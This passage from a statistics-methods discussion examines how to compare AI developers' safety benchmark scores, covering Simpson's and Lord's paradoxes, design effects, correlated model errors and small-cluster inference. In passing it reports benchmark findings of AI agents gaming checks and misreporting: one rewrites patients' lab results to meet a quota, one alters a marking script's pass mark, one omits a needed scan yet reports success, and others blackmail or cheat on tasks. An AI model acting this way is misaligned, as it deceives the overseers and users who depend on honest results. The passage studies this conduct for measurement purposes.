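The estimate of 0.363 is also biased downward, because a regression that includes both developer effects and a previous score underestimates the carry-over when each developer has only a few observations. Economists call this **Nickell bias**, after Stephen Nickell.

Suppose each developer has three models whose scores vary at random around a fixed level, so the true carry-over is zero. Removing the developer effect then amounts to regressing the change from the second model to the third on the change from the first to the second. The second score is added in the earlier change and subtracted in the later one, so if the second model scores high by chance, the developer appears to rise and then fall. The regression therefore gives a carry-over of −0.5 instead of 0. With a true carry-over of 0.5, it gives −0.25.

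Adding more developers does not reduce the bias, because it affects each of them. Only longer histories reduce it. With five models per developer, a true carry-over of 0.5 is still estimated at about 0.09. The LMArena panel has about nine changes of flagship per developer. In a simple panel of that length, Nickell's formula gives an estimate of 0.36 when the true carry-over is roughly 0.55. This is a rough guide, since the formula assumes equally long histories and no other variables. But the bias probably makes developers' strengths look less persistent than they are and catching up look faster. Most safety benchmarks cover far fewer successive models per developer, so the bias would be worse there.

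### Lord's paradox

Analysts who have an earlier safety score can subtract it from the later one and compare the changes, or they can include it in the regression as a baseline. The two methods can give different answers from the same data.

Suppose developer A's models averaged 80 on a safety test both last year and this year, while developer B's averaged 60 in both years. Among each developer's several product lines, a line that scored 10 points higher than another last year scores 5 points higher this year, so the slope on the earlier score is 0.5.

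| Developer | Earlier score | Later score | Change | Expected later score for a line that earlier scored 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 0 | 75 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 0 | 65 |
| Difference | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The change scores show no difference between the developers. Baseline adjustment compares lines with equal earlier scores and puts A ahead by 10. In general,

adjusted difference = later difference − slope × earlier difference = 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 10

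The change score is the same formula with a slope of 1. Ding and Li (2019) show in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* that this follows from arithmetic and holds for any data. The two methods agree only if the slope is 1 or the developers started with the same score.

Frederic Lord described the puzzle in 1967 using the weights of university students. Neither the men's nor the women's average weight changed over the year, so one statistician found no effect of sex on weight gain. Another compared men and women with the same starting weight and found that the men had gained more.

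Suppose A introduced new safety training this year and B did not. The choice of method depends on how A would have scored without the training. Using change scores assumes that A would have changed as much as B, which is the parallel trends assumption. Neither changed, so under this assumption the training had no effect. Adjusting for the baseline assumes that A's models would have done as well as B's models with the same earlier scores. B's line predicts 70 for an earlier score of 80, so under this assumption the training added 10 points. We cannot tell from the scores which assumption is correct, because nobody observed A without the training.

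If A's lead comes from lasting traits, such as a strict usage policy, the change score is closer to the truth. If it came largely from passing luck, baseline adjustment is closer, because A's score would have been expected to fall but stayed at 80. Ding and Li suggest calculating both estimates and treating them as limits. When the slope is between 0 and 1 and the group that received the treatment started higher, the change score gives the lower estimate and baseline adjustment the higher one. The true effect lies between them, here from 0 to 10, if either method's assumption is correct, but it can lie outside that range if both are wrong.

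Contrary to many writers, who have concluded that the two methods answer different questions, Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023) argue in *Lord's 'paradox' explained* that researchers usually want the same thing from both. They want the effect on the part of the change that the earlier score had not already determined. On this view, a developer whose lead would otherwise halve each year has to add something new each year to keep it. A adds 10 points and loses 10, and the change score shows only the net change of zero.

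They support this with simulated weights in which men are 12 kg heavier than women at both times and the true effect of sex, with starting weight held fixed, is 6 kg. The change score gave an estimate of 0 kg. Adjusting for starting weight gave the correct 6.0 kg when that weight was measured exactly, but 7.8 kg when it was measured with error. Adjusting for the average of two error-prone measurements gave 7.0 kg.

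Noise in the earlier score flattens the slope, so the adjustment subtracts too little of the initial difference and makes the developer that was already ahead look better than it should. In the simulation, the slope fell from 0.5 to about 0.35. The same fall in the A and B example would raise A's advantage from 10 points to 13. Averaging two earlier safety tests would reduce the problem if both measure the same thing.

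### Controlling for a mediator

Baseline adjustment can also remove part of what the analyst wants to measure. A's careful practices raised last year's score as well as this year's, so the earlier score is a mediator between A's practices and its present safety. Holding it fixed leaves out the improvement those practices had already produced by last year. A customer choosing between the two developers should look at the full 20 points.

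The same mistake is easy to make with capability, which may mediate the effect of compute on safety. If compute makes models safer only by making them more capable, an analyst who compares models of equal capability will find no effect of compute. The analyst would be right that compute doesn't help by any other route, but wrong to conclude that it doesn't help at all.

Such a control can even make a helpful factor look harmful. Suppose two models are equally capable, but one used twice the compute. The other must have had some other advantage, perhaps cleaner data. If cleaner data also makes models safer, the model with less compute will be the safer one, and compute will appear to reduce safety. Tennant and colleagues simulated a related case by adding physical activity, which depended on sex and affected weight at both times. Baseline adjustment then gave 2.4 kg instead of 6 kg. A more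 elaborate method that used the activity data recovered the right answer, but only when starting weight was measured without error. Analysts of AI models rarely have the equivalent data, because developers seldom describe their training data in enough detail to compare it.

Size raises the same question in the health-robot study. Developers decide how large their models are, and some release many small ones that run on cheap hardware. If small models are less safe, this decision is one way a developer affects safety, and controlling for size removes that effect. Even a between-family variance of exactly zero would then show only that developers do not differ in safety among models of the same size and date. A hospital choosing among the models developers actually offer would still find large differences.

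## Holding the developer or the date fixed

A regression can adjust for size or date only as well as the analyst has measured them. The alternative is to compare models from the same developer, or models released in the same month. Comparing two OpenAI models, for example, holds the developer fixed even if nobody has measured some relevant facts about OpenAI.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What still varies | Question it can answer |
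|---|---|---|---|
| All models pooled | Nothing | Developer, date, size, training | Do capability and safety go together, for whatever reason? |
| Models released in one window | Date, roughly | Developer, size, training | Among current models, are the more capable ones safer? |
| Successive models of one developer | Developer | Date, size, training and everything that changed across the industry | Has this developer's safety improved as its capability rose? |
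| Sizes within one model generation | Developer, date and most of the training method | Size | Does a larger version of the same model behave more safely? |

Comparing a model with its successor from the same developer does not remove the shared trend, and neither does a regression with developer effects alone. A size ladder is a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way, at several sizes, and releases together. Comparing models within a ladder removes both developer differences and the shared trend, but their capability varies only through size. Much of the recent gain in capability came from training models to reason at length, and a size ladder can't show how that kind of gain affects safety.

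### Simpson's paradox

Holding the developer fixed can reverse a result. Suppose that three invented developers each release three models in a row.

| Developer | Capability of the three models | Safety of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| P | 130, 134, 138 | 50, 48, 46 |
| Q | 140, 144, 148 | 65, 63, 61 |
| R | 150, 154, 158 | 80, 78, 76 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between capability and safety is 0.87, and ten more points of capability go with about 12 more points of safety. Within each developer the correlation is −1, because every new model is four points more capable and two points less safe than the developer's previous one. Statisticians call such a reversal **Simpson's paradox**, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

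The reversal happens because the pooled covariance combines differences between developers with changes within each developer. The developers' averages differ from the overall average by (−10, −15), (0, 0) and (10, 15), with capability first. Each developer has three models, so the products sum to 3 × (150 + 0 + 150) = 900. The changes within each developer contribute −16, or −48 for all three. The total is 852, which is positive because the gaps between developers are much larger than the changes within them. If the developers' safety scores had stayed constant at 48, 63 and 78, the pooled correlation would be 0.93, even though no developer's models had become safer.

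Both figures are correct. R is a good choice for a customer choosing among the nine models, because it is the most capable and safest developer. But we should expect R's next model to be a little less safe, while the pooled correlation suggests the opposite. The paradox can also appear when the groups are periods. In the earlier example of developers X, Y and Z, the pooled slope was 0.47 and the slope within each year was −0.2.

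### Pooled and within-developer correlations in one audit

Wang and colleagues calculated both kinds of correlation for real models. They measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions), and safety in two ways. For misalignment safety, each model made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information, and its score was the share of decisions in which it did neither. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. For jailbreak safety, they gave each model 50 forbidden requests, using three published jailbreak prompts.

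The panel began with 21 models from 2024 and 2025 and later grew to 41 models from 12 developers. Forty of the models have a misalignment score. Six developers had at least four models each, enough to calculate a rough correlation within each developer. All the correlations below are between capability and safety, with higher safety scores meaning safer models.

| Models compared | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety | Number of models |
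|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | −0.44 | +0.08 | 21 |
| Enlarged panel | −0.16 | +0.34 | 40 and 41 |
| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Average within the six developers | −0.14 | +0.26 | 30 |

The average correlations within developers, −0.14 and +0.26, are close to the pooled values of −0.16 and +0.34, so differences between developers did not create the pooled correlations, and there is no Simpson's paradox. However, hardly any individual developer matches these averages. Capability and safety rise together at Anthropic and OpenAI, but safety falls as capability rises at Meta, Google and Mistral.

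With so few models, this split could be due to chance. Four models without ties can be ranked in 24 orders, and 18 of these give a rank correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative. Mistral's −1.00 is more unusual, but a perfect correlation in either direction occurs by chance one time in twelve. If the models are independent, the standard error of the averages is about 0.20, so neither average differs clearly from zero. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on safety, so their ranking depends on small differences.

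Wang and colleagues adjust only for the two knowledge tests, not for release date, so the shared trend remains in every row of the table. OpenAI's models, for example, include GPT-4o, the later GPT-4.1 and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano, so they differ in both date and size. If resistance to jailbreaks improved across the industry during these years, the trend alone could produce an average of +0.26.

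The enlarged panel suggests, but does not establish, that date matters. The correlation between capability and misalignment safety was +0.07 among the 19 added models, compared with −0.44 in the original panel. To check whether the new mix of developers explained the change, the researchers drew sets of 21 models with the original mix from the enlarged panel. The typical correlation in these sets was −0.17, so the mix alone does not explain the change. But the 95% interval for the change from the original to the enlarged panel runs from −0.25 to +0.78, and the researchers do not claim that newer models behave differently.

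### Differences between developers at equal capability

In the same data, misalignment safety scores differ much more between developers than between capability levels. Three models with nearly the same capability score had safety scores of 0.99 (o3-mini), 0.70 (Grok 4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek-V3).

Wang and colleagues ranked the models of the seven developers with at least three models by safety, subtracted the part that capability predicted, and calculated how much of the remaining variation lay between developers. The share was 51% for misalignment safety and 67% for jailbreak safety. Dividing 33 models into seven groups would account for about 19% of the variation by chance. After a correction for the number of groups, the effect sizes were 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreaks. Leaving out one developer at a time gave effect sizes from 0.27 to 0.39 for misalignment and from 0.41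 to 0.69 for jailbreaks.

By comparison, the squared correlations between capability and safety in the enlarged panel are only 0.03 and 0.12. For these models, the developer predicts safety better than the score on a knowledge test does. This does not show that the developers' safety practices are the reason, because two knowledge tests miss much of what makes a model good at acting on its own, and the developers' models also differ in age.

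### What happens when the sample of developers changes

R-Judge gives a model records of what an AI agent did and asks whether the behaviour was unsafe. Its specificity is the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless. In a panel of seven models, specificity appeared to trade off against safety on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, so models that judged harmless behaviour well seemed more willing to do harm themselves. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02, but this result is also fragile, because removing a single developer moves it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. The correlation between specificity and MMLU, a capability benchmark, also shrank as the panel grew, from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 in 20.

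Wang and colleagues also estimated uncertainty by resampling whole developers, since models from the same developer may resemble each other. They drew eight developers from the original eight with repeats allowed, so a draw could include some developers more than once and leave others out. For every possible draw, they recalculated the correlation using all the models of each developer drawn. The interval covers the middle 95% of these correlations.

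The strongest association in the audit was between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety. After adjustment for capability, their correlation across 19 models was +0.72, with an interval of +0.17 to +0.97 from resampling developers. Some correlation is expected, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would be +0.46, with an interval of −0.22 to +0.90. The intervals for the other eight capability-adjusted combinations of benchmark and outcome all include zero.

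In the same 20 models, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks and −0.41 with misalignment safety. This is a clear difference of −1.00, and resampling developers gives an interval from −1.49 to −0.59. Models in this group that did better on knowledge tests tended to finish more tasks but not to behave more safely.

In the enlarged panel, the researchers' published interval for the correlation between capability and jailbreak safety is +0.03 to +0.60. They computed it by resampling individual models as if they were independent, and did not resample developers for this or the panel's other correlations between capability and safety. Since the interval barely excludes zero, it is weak evidence that more capable models resist jailbreaks better.

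### Successive models of one developer

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* compares nine pairs of models, each consisting of a 2025 model and a later one from the same family. The test gives an agent a numerical target that it cannot reach honestly. In one scenario, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite at least 50 eligible patients, but only 30 qualified. One model rewrote the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients so that they would qualify. Each model ran 40 scenarios in two wordings, and a panel of four AI models judged whether it had knowingly broken the rules. The rates below are violation rates, so lower is safer.

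| Family | Earlier model | Later model | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (4.1 to 4.20) | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT (5.1 to 5.5) | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus (4.5 to 4.7) | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM (4.6 to 5.1) | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
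| MiniMax M | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini Pro (3.0 to 3.1) | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

Only the rises in Grok and GPT are clearly larger than the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. The results for the severity of violations are slightly better for three of the families that improved. GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro had lower average severity scores than their predecessors, and the intervals for these differences exclude zero.

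One row can't separate a developer's own progress from the shared trend, but all nine together can help, because a strong trend would have moved them all in the same direction. The average change is +1.3 points, with a standard error of about 3.7, so these families show no clear overall change in safety. The changes span almost 35 points, so what each developer did mattered more than any trend they shared.

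The benchmark does not measure capability, though. We can assume that each successor is more capable, but we do not know by how much, so we cannot check whether the families that gained the most capability also changed the most in safety.

Two pairs of models from the same family can also give opposite answers. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested three generations of Google's Gemini models on 350 prompts that invited the model to flatter the user or agree with something false. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. With no special instructions, the average was 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. Comparing 2.0 with 2.5 would show sycophancy getting worse, and comparing 2.5 with 3.0 would show it improving.

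These averages mix model sizes, because the study included no large "Pro" model for Gemini 2.0. But the mid-sized Flash models alone follow the same pattern, averaging 1.43, 1.71 and 1.53 over three sets of instructions. If capability rose with each generation, sycophancy neither rose nor fell steadily with it.

A weakness of the study is that Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was both the main judge and one of the models judged. DeepSeek's V3 rescored a sample and was about half a point more lenient than Gemini in all three generations, so Gemini does not seem to have favoured its own generation. But when five people scored 73 responses, their sycophancy scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with Gemini's. Keough was one of the five, and three others were relatives.

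A single developer's models can improve much faster on another test. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often chatbots encourage emotional attachment, for example by flattering users or failing to say that they are not human. Across 3,147 checks, xAI's violation rate fell from 67.3% for Grok 3 to 13.8% for Grok 4.7 in 19 months. Between April and September 2026, OpenAI's lowest rate fell from 27.2% (GPT-5.5) to 19.2% (GPT-6 Astra), while the rate across three Claude Opus models fell only from 30.8% to 28.6% between February and September. The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%, so any shared trend did not affect every developer equally.

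The researchers published their prompts in May 2026, so developers could have trained the September models to do well on them. To check for this, Huang and colleagues kept a second set of longer conversations private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also had the lowest violation rates on that set, at 20.1% and 24.0%, so memorising the public prompts cannot explain all of the progress. A developer could still have trained its models on the published rules, which would improve the scores on both sets.

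The models released in September can also be compared with each other. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score higher than Grok 4.7 on the Artificial Analysis index but violated more checks (19.2% and 28.6%, against 13.8%). The shared trend cannot explain this difference, because the models came out in the same month. With only one model per developer, however, the difference could come from capability or from anything else that distinguishes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

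### Different sizes of one model

Three of these studies also compare a smaller model with a larger one from the same generation. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) adds one more comparison. Models received 400 requests for advice from fictional people with few real options, such as someone without legal papers, and an AI judge scored how safe the advice would be to follow.

| Models, smaller to larger | Measure | Smaller | Larger | Safer model |
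|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 32B | Attachment violations, higher is worse | 61.2% | 54.9% | Larger |
| gpt-oss, 20B to 120B | Constraint violations, higher is worse | 28.8% | 36.2% | Smaller |
| Qwen3.6, 27B to Max-Preview | Constraint violations, higher is worse | 43.8% | 28.8% | Larger |
| Gemini 2.5, Flash to Pro | Sycophancy from 1 to 5, higher is worse | 1.71 | 1.94 | Smaller |
| Gemini 3.0, Flash to Pro | Sycophancy from 1 to 5, higher is worse | 1.53 | 1.46 | Larger |
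| gpt-oss, 20B to 120B | Safety of advice from 1 to 5, higher is safer | 1.95 | 2.04 | Larger |

The Qwen3 models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters, form the only series with more than two models. From smallest to largest, their violation rates were 61.2%, 65.1%, 57.1%, 57.0% and 54.9%, an average fall of about 1.5 percentage points for each doubling in size. The decline is uneven, since the 4B model did worse than the 1.7B model, and the 8B and 14B models were practically equal. It is also small compared with the gap of about 40 points between the largest Qwen3 model and Grok 4.7, so size explains little of how developers differ on this test.

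Of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, the larger broke constraints more often in one test but gave slightly safer advice in another. Neither result is strong. In the constraint test, the larger model misbehaved in ten runs where the smaller one did not, and the reverse happened in four runs. Even if the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance almost one time in five.

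The recorded runs suggest why extra capability can make a model's behaviour either safer or less safe. One scenario set a target pass rate of at least 85% for a group of students. The 20B model ran the marking script, got 71% and stopped. The 120B model read the script, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried other values until the script reported that everyone had passed. In another scenario, the Qwen3.6 pair were asked to keep medical tests under a cost limit. The larger model included an abdominal scan that the patient needed, while the smaller model left it out and reported success.

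The Qwen3.6 and Gemini rows are weaker evidence about the effect of size. Google does not publish the sizes of its models, and Alibaba does not publish the size of Max-Preview. A flagship and a cheaper model from the same developer may also have been trained differently. The Gemini results reverse between generations, which would be strange if size alone determined sycophancy. Even in the cleaner ladders, a developer may put more effort into the safety training of its largest model, and this would look like an effect of size.

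A tighter comparison keeps the model fixed and changes only how long it may reason before answering. Huang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning and with allowances of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The violation rates were practically the same, at 30.8%, 31.2%, 31.6% and 30.9%. They did not measure how much capability the extra reasoning added, but in an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index, extra reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by three points. The result applies only to longer reasoning by a finished model. Training a model to reason changes the network, which could also change how the model behaves towards users.

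## Why developers are not independent observations

The usual formulas for the standard error of a comparison assume that observations are independent. But models from one developer share training methods and often a base model. Even models from different developers may share web data, published techniques and the judge that grades them. A table of forty models can therefore provide much less evidence than forty independent models would.

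### Several models from one developer

Suppose a table has N models, m from each developer, and the safety scores of two models from the same developer have a correlation of r. If all N scores were independent with variance σ², their average would have a variance of σ²/N. Dependence multiplies that variance by the **design effect**:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of models from each developer and r is the correlation between models from the same developer. The 1 stands for a model's own variance, and each of the developer's other m − 1 models adds a fraction r of it. Dividing the total number of models, N, by the design effect gives the effective number of models. With 40 models, four from each of ten developers, and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 40 models carry as much information as 16 independent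 ones.

Testing more models from the same ten developers soon adds little information. If results for models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, testing 100 models from each gives the equivalent of 19.8 independent observations, and testing more can never raise that above 10/0.5 = 20.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, since Wang and colleagues attributed somewhat less than half of the variation in one safety score to the developer, and somewhat more than half in the other. Models from the same developer also scored similarly in results from the safety company Gray Swan. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two Claude models each cheated 4.1% of the time on tasks with a loophole, while a Gemini model cheated 62.8% of the time. Hidden malicious instructions compromised two Gemini 4 models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared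 with 94.3% for one Nvidia model.

For a regression slope, the design effect also depends on how similar a developer's capability scores are. If they have a correlation of r_C and the residuals have a correlation of r_e, then

design effect of the slope = 1 + (m − 1) × r_C × r_e

With both correlations at 0.5, the design effect is 1.75, and the 40 models are equivalent to about 23 independent ones. If all of a developer's models share a trait, such as published weights, r_C is 1 and the effective number drops back to 16.

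### Dependence between developers

Averaging each developer's models into one row removes the dependence within developers but not the dependence between them. If the scores of G developers correlate with one another at r, the same reasoning gives

effective number of developers = G / [1 + (G − 1) × r]

Ten developers with a pairwise correlation of 0.3 count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent observations. Twenty would count as 3.0, and the figure cannot exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3, however many developers are added. If any two models from different developers in the table of 40 also correlate at 0.3, the whole table counts as about three independent models.

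Analysts usually deal with dependence by clustering standard errors by developer. This allows for any pattern of dependence within a developer but assumes that developers are independent of each other. The formula estimates uncertainty from how much the developers differ, so it misses any influence that moves all of them together. For the average of the ten developers above, the clustered variance would be about 0.07σ², while the true variance is 0.37σ², so the standard error is too small by a factor of 2.3.

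Whether a shared influence matters depends on the question. Time effects remove an influence that is equal for all developers. Without them, that influence still affects the industry's average safety score and any pooled slope that relies on changes over time.

Dependence within groups of developers is harder to remove. If developers of open-weight models share one influence and developers of closed models share another, subtracting the period average leaves the difference between the two influences in the data. Comparing open and closed developers could then be little better than comparing two observations, however many companies are in each group.

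### How often models share errors

The 0.3 in the example is an assumption. Measuring it would require safety scores from the same developers over many periods, and those scores do not exist yet. Researchers have instead measured how often different developers' models make the same mistakes on test questions.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used two public multiple-choice leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

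Most of the agreement between models' errors does not depend on their having the same developer. In a regression on the first leaderboard, a typical pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions both got wrong. A shared company added 6.6 percentage points, and a shared architecture added 7.6. On the second leaderboard, the baseline was 60% and a shared company added only 2.2 points. Clustering by developer accounts for the added agreement within a company but not for the much larger agreement across companies.

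More accurate models also shared more errors. On the second leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. The leading developers, which interest people most, may therefore be the least independent. But the shared errors may instead come from the test, if very good models mostly fail on questions with wrong answer keys or misleading wording.

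Random guessing is also too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this using 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two models that both get a given question wrong would choose the same answer. It then measures how far the pair exceeds that level, on a scale where 0 means no excess and 1 means the maximum possible.

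They also measured how similarly the models write, using a compression program that shortens two texts more when they share patterns. The fifth of pairs with the most similar writing had an average excess of 0.167, and the least similar fifth had 0.086, so even models that write quite differently share more errors than the baseline predicts. The correction probably understates the total dependence, because a misconception common to all 38 models raises the baseline and so isn't counted in the excess.

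After controlling for capability and similarity of meaning, the partial rank correlation between dissimilar writing and shared errors averaged −0.216 across the ten benchmarks. The 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so Tieman and Markou resampled models instead of pairs to estimate uncertainty. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four. The interval for the average, −0.309 to −0.122, is probably too narrow because it treats the benchmarks as independent, although the same models took all ten.

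The highest measured correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The three pairwise correlations averaged 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.2, independent forecasters. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so three people would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5. The comparison is rough because those studies used different questions.

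We can use these figures to judge how much evidence agreement among several models provides. They don't measure how strongly developers' average safety scores move together, because two models can fail on different prompts and still have the same average. But they show that models from separate companies are related.

### Where the resemblance comes from

The most direct link between developers is a shared base model. Developers also use **distillation**, which means training one model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek, for instance, used the outputs of its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. These distilled models resemble their base models in some ways, but *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) found them consistently less safe.

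Some links between developers are not public. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An analyst who put these models in separate clusters would count nearly the same answers twice.

Developers also train on much of the same public text, which could teach their models the same misconceptions. The evidence for this is indirect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. All four got the same six questions wrong, and most of the errors that GPT-4.1 shared with the Claude models were ones that each model repeated confidently. Shared training data could explain this, but so could flawed questions, and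 the sample is very small.

Published techniques spread quickly, as the first reasoning models did within months. Safety methods spread the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard on which seven experts grade nine companies, treats interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and monitoring of a model's written reasoning as the field's dominant methods. The experts objected that "detection is not prevention". If they are right, every developer that relies on these methods shares the same weakness.

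People also carry methods between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so Anthropic began with some of the same ideas about training and safety as OpenAI. The effect of such moves on safety scores is hard to isolate, because shared publications and data would also make two developers' models look alike.

The graders are another source of dependence. Many safety benchmarks use one language model to judge all the others, so a mistake in the judge's standards affects every score. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself. It overrated less accurate models, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake, and the overrating was often worse for models from its own company. A panel of judges helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

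Developers also react to one another, more visibly in their policies than in their scores. Raman and colleagues found no sign in LMArena scores that a stronger rival led to a stronger next model. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits, and some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. From 2024 to 2026, the same four gradually reversed their bans on military use. Counting these as four independent decisions would overstate the evidence about how developers behave under pressure.

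Some measures make developers' results depend on one another, because any score that measures one developer relative to the rest will change when the rest change. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, studied 106,134 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, from the summer of 2024. Claude models' share of all comparisons fell from 34.6% to 16.4% because 14 newly added models took up 57% of the later comparisons. Claude models' success against the same opponents hardly changed.

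### Testing with few developers

Even if developers were independent, a dozen of them would be too few for the usual clustered standard errors. To calculate one, the analyst multiplies each observation's capability deviation c_it by its residual e_it and adds up the products for each developer:

s_i = sum over t of c_it × e_it

variance of the slope = (sum over i of s_i²) / (sum of all c_it²)²

In the nine observations from developers X, Y and Z, the three sums are 18.5, −24.9 and 6.5. They give the pooled slope of 0.47 a clustered standard error of 0.050, compared with an ordinary standard error of 0.091. Clustering is meant to allow for dependence, but here it makes the slope look almost twice as precise. Fitting the line forces the three sums to add up to zero, which hides part of their true variation. The usual small-sample correction raises the clustered standard error only to 0.066,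 and neither version shows that the slope comes entirely from the shared trend.

A standard error that is too small causes too many false positives. For a simple average over equally sized developers with normally distributed scores, a test with the usual threshold of 1.96 should give a false positive 5% of the time, but it does so about 8% of the time with ten developers, 12% with five and 19% with three. A threshold from the t distribution corrects this simple case, but not cases where a few developers dominate the estimate.

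A common remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap, which the economists Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller proposed for this purpose in 2008. To test whether capability has any association with safety, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Fit the regression without capability and keep the residuals.
2. Toss a coin for each developer. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of all that developer's residuals.
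3. Add the residuals back to the fitted values to make artificial safety scores, and calculate the t statistic for capability from them.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the artificial t statistic is at least as large as the real one.

The wild cluster bootstrap randomly keeps or flips the signs of all of a developer's residuals together, which preserves dependence within developers. But it does this independently for each developer, which removes any dependence between them, so it fails to account for that dependence, as the clustered standard error does. Five developers also allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, and two of these always reproduce the real result or its mirror image. The p-value therefore cannot go below 2/32, or about 6%, so no result from five developers can be significant at the 5% level. With ten developers, the minimum is 0.2%.

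A permutation test shuffles labels between developers instead. Suppose four of ten developers publish their models' weights. There are 210 ways to choose four developers out of ten, and the analyst checks how many of them give a safety gap at least as large as the real one. This test requires **exchangeability**, meaning that if publishing weights made no difference, swapping the labels would not change the joint distribution of the scores. Ten developers that are all equally correlated satisfy this, so the test remains valid when a common influence affects them all equally. The assumption fails if the four open developers also share a country, a regulator or a base model that the other six do not.

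Bertamini and colleagues applied all of these methods to one dataset to examine whether European countries with faster growth in AI hiring, relative to all hiring, had slower employment growth. They used data from 24 countries over six years and included country and year effects. A one-standard-deviation rise in the hiring index was associated with 0.47 percentage points less employment growth, but the p-value depended on the method.

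| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 0.037 |
| Permutation test | 0.045 |
| Clustered standard error, 24 clusters | 0.061 |
| Clustered standard error, 2.3 effective clusters | 0.25 |

The last row reflects how unevenly the countries contributed. Estonia alone supplied 61% of the sum of squared s_i, so the 24 countries were equivalent to only about 2.3 countries contributing equally. A different calculation, in which Türkiye had the largest share at 47%, gave 3.2, and an alternative weighting gave 5.5. The researchers warn that the 0.25 is uninformative, because the test never gave a significant result in simulations with data this concentrated.

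A simpler check is to leave out one cluster at a time, as Wang and colleagues did with developers. Without Türkiye, the estimate shrank from −0.47 to −0.35, and without Estonia it grew to −0.73. This check shows which cluster the result depends on, but it does not produce a probability.

The effective number of clusters also limits what a study can detect. Bertamini and colleagues use this approximation for the smallest effect that a test at the 5% level would find 80% of the time:

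smallest detectable effect = (t_0.975 + t_0.80) × standard error

The two t values come from the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the effective number of clusters.

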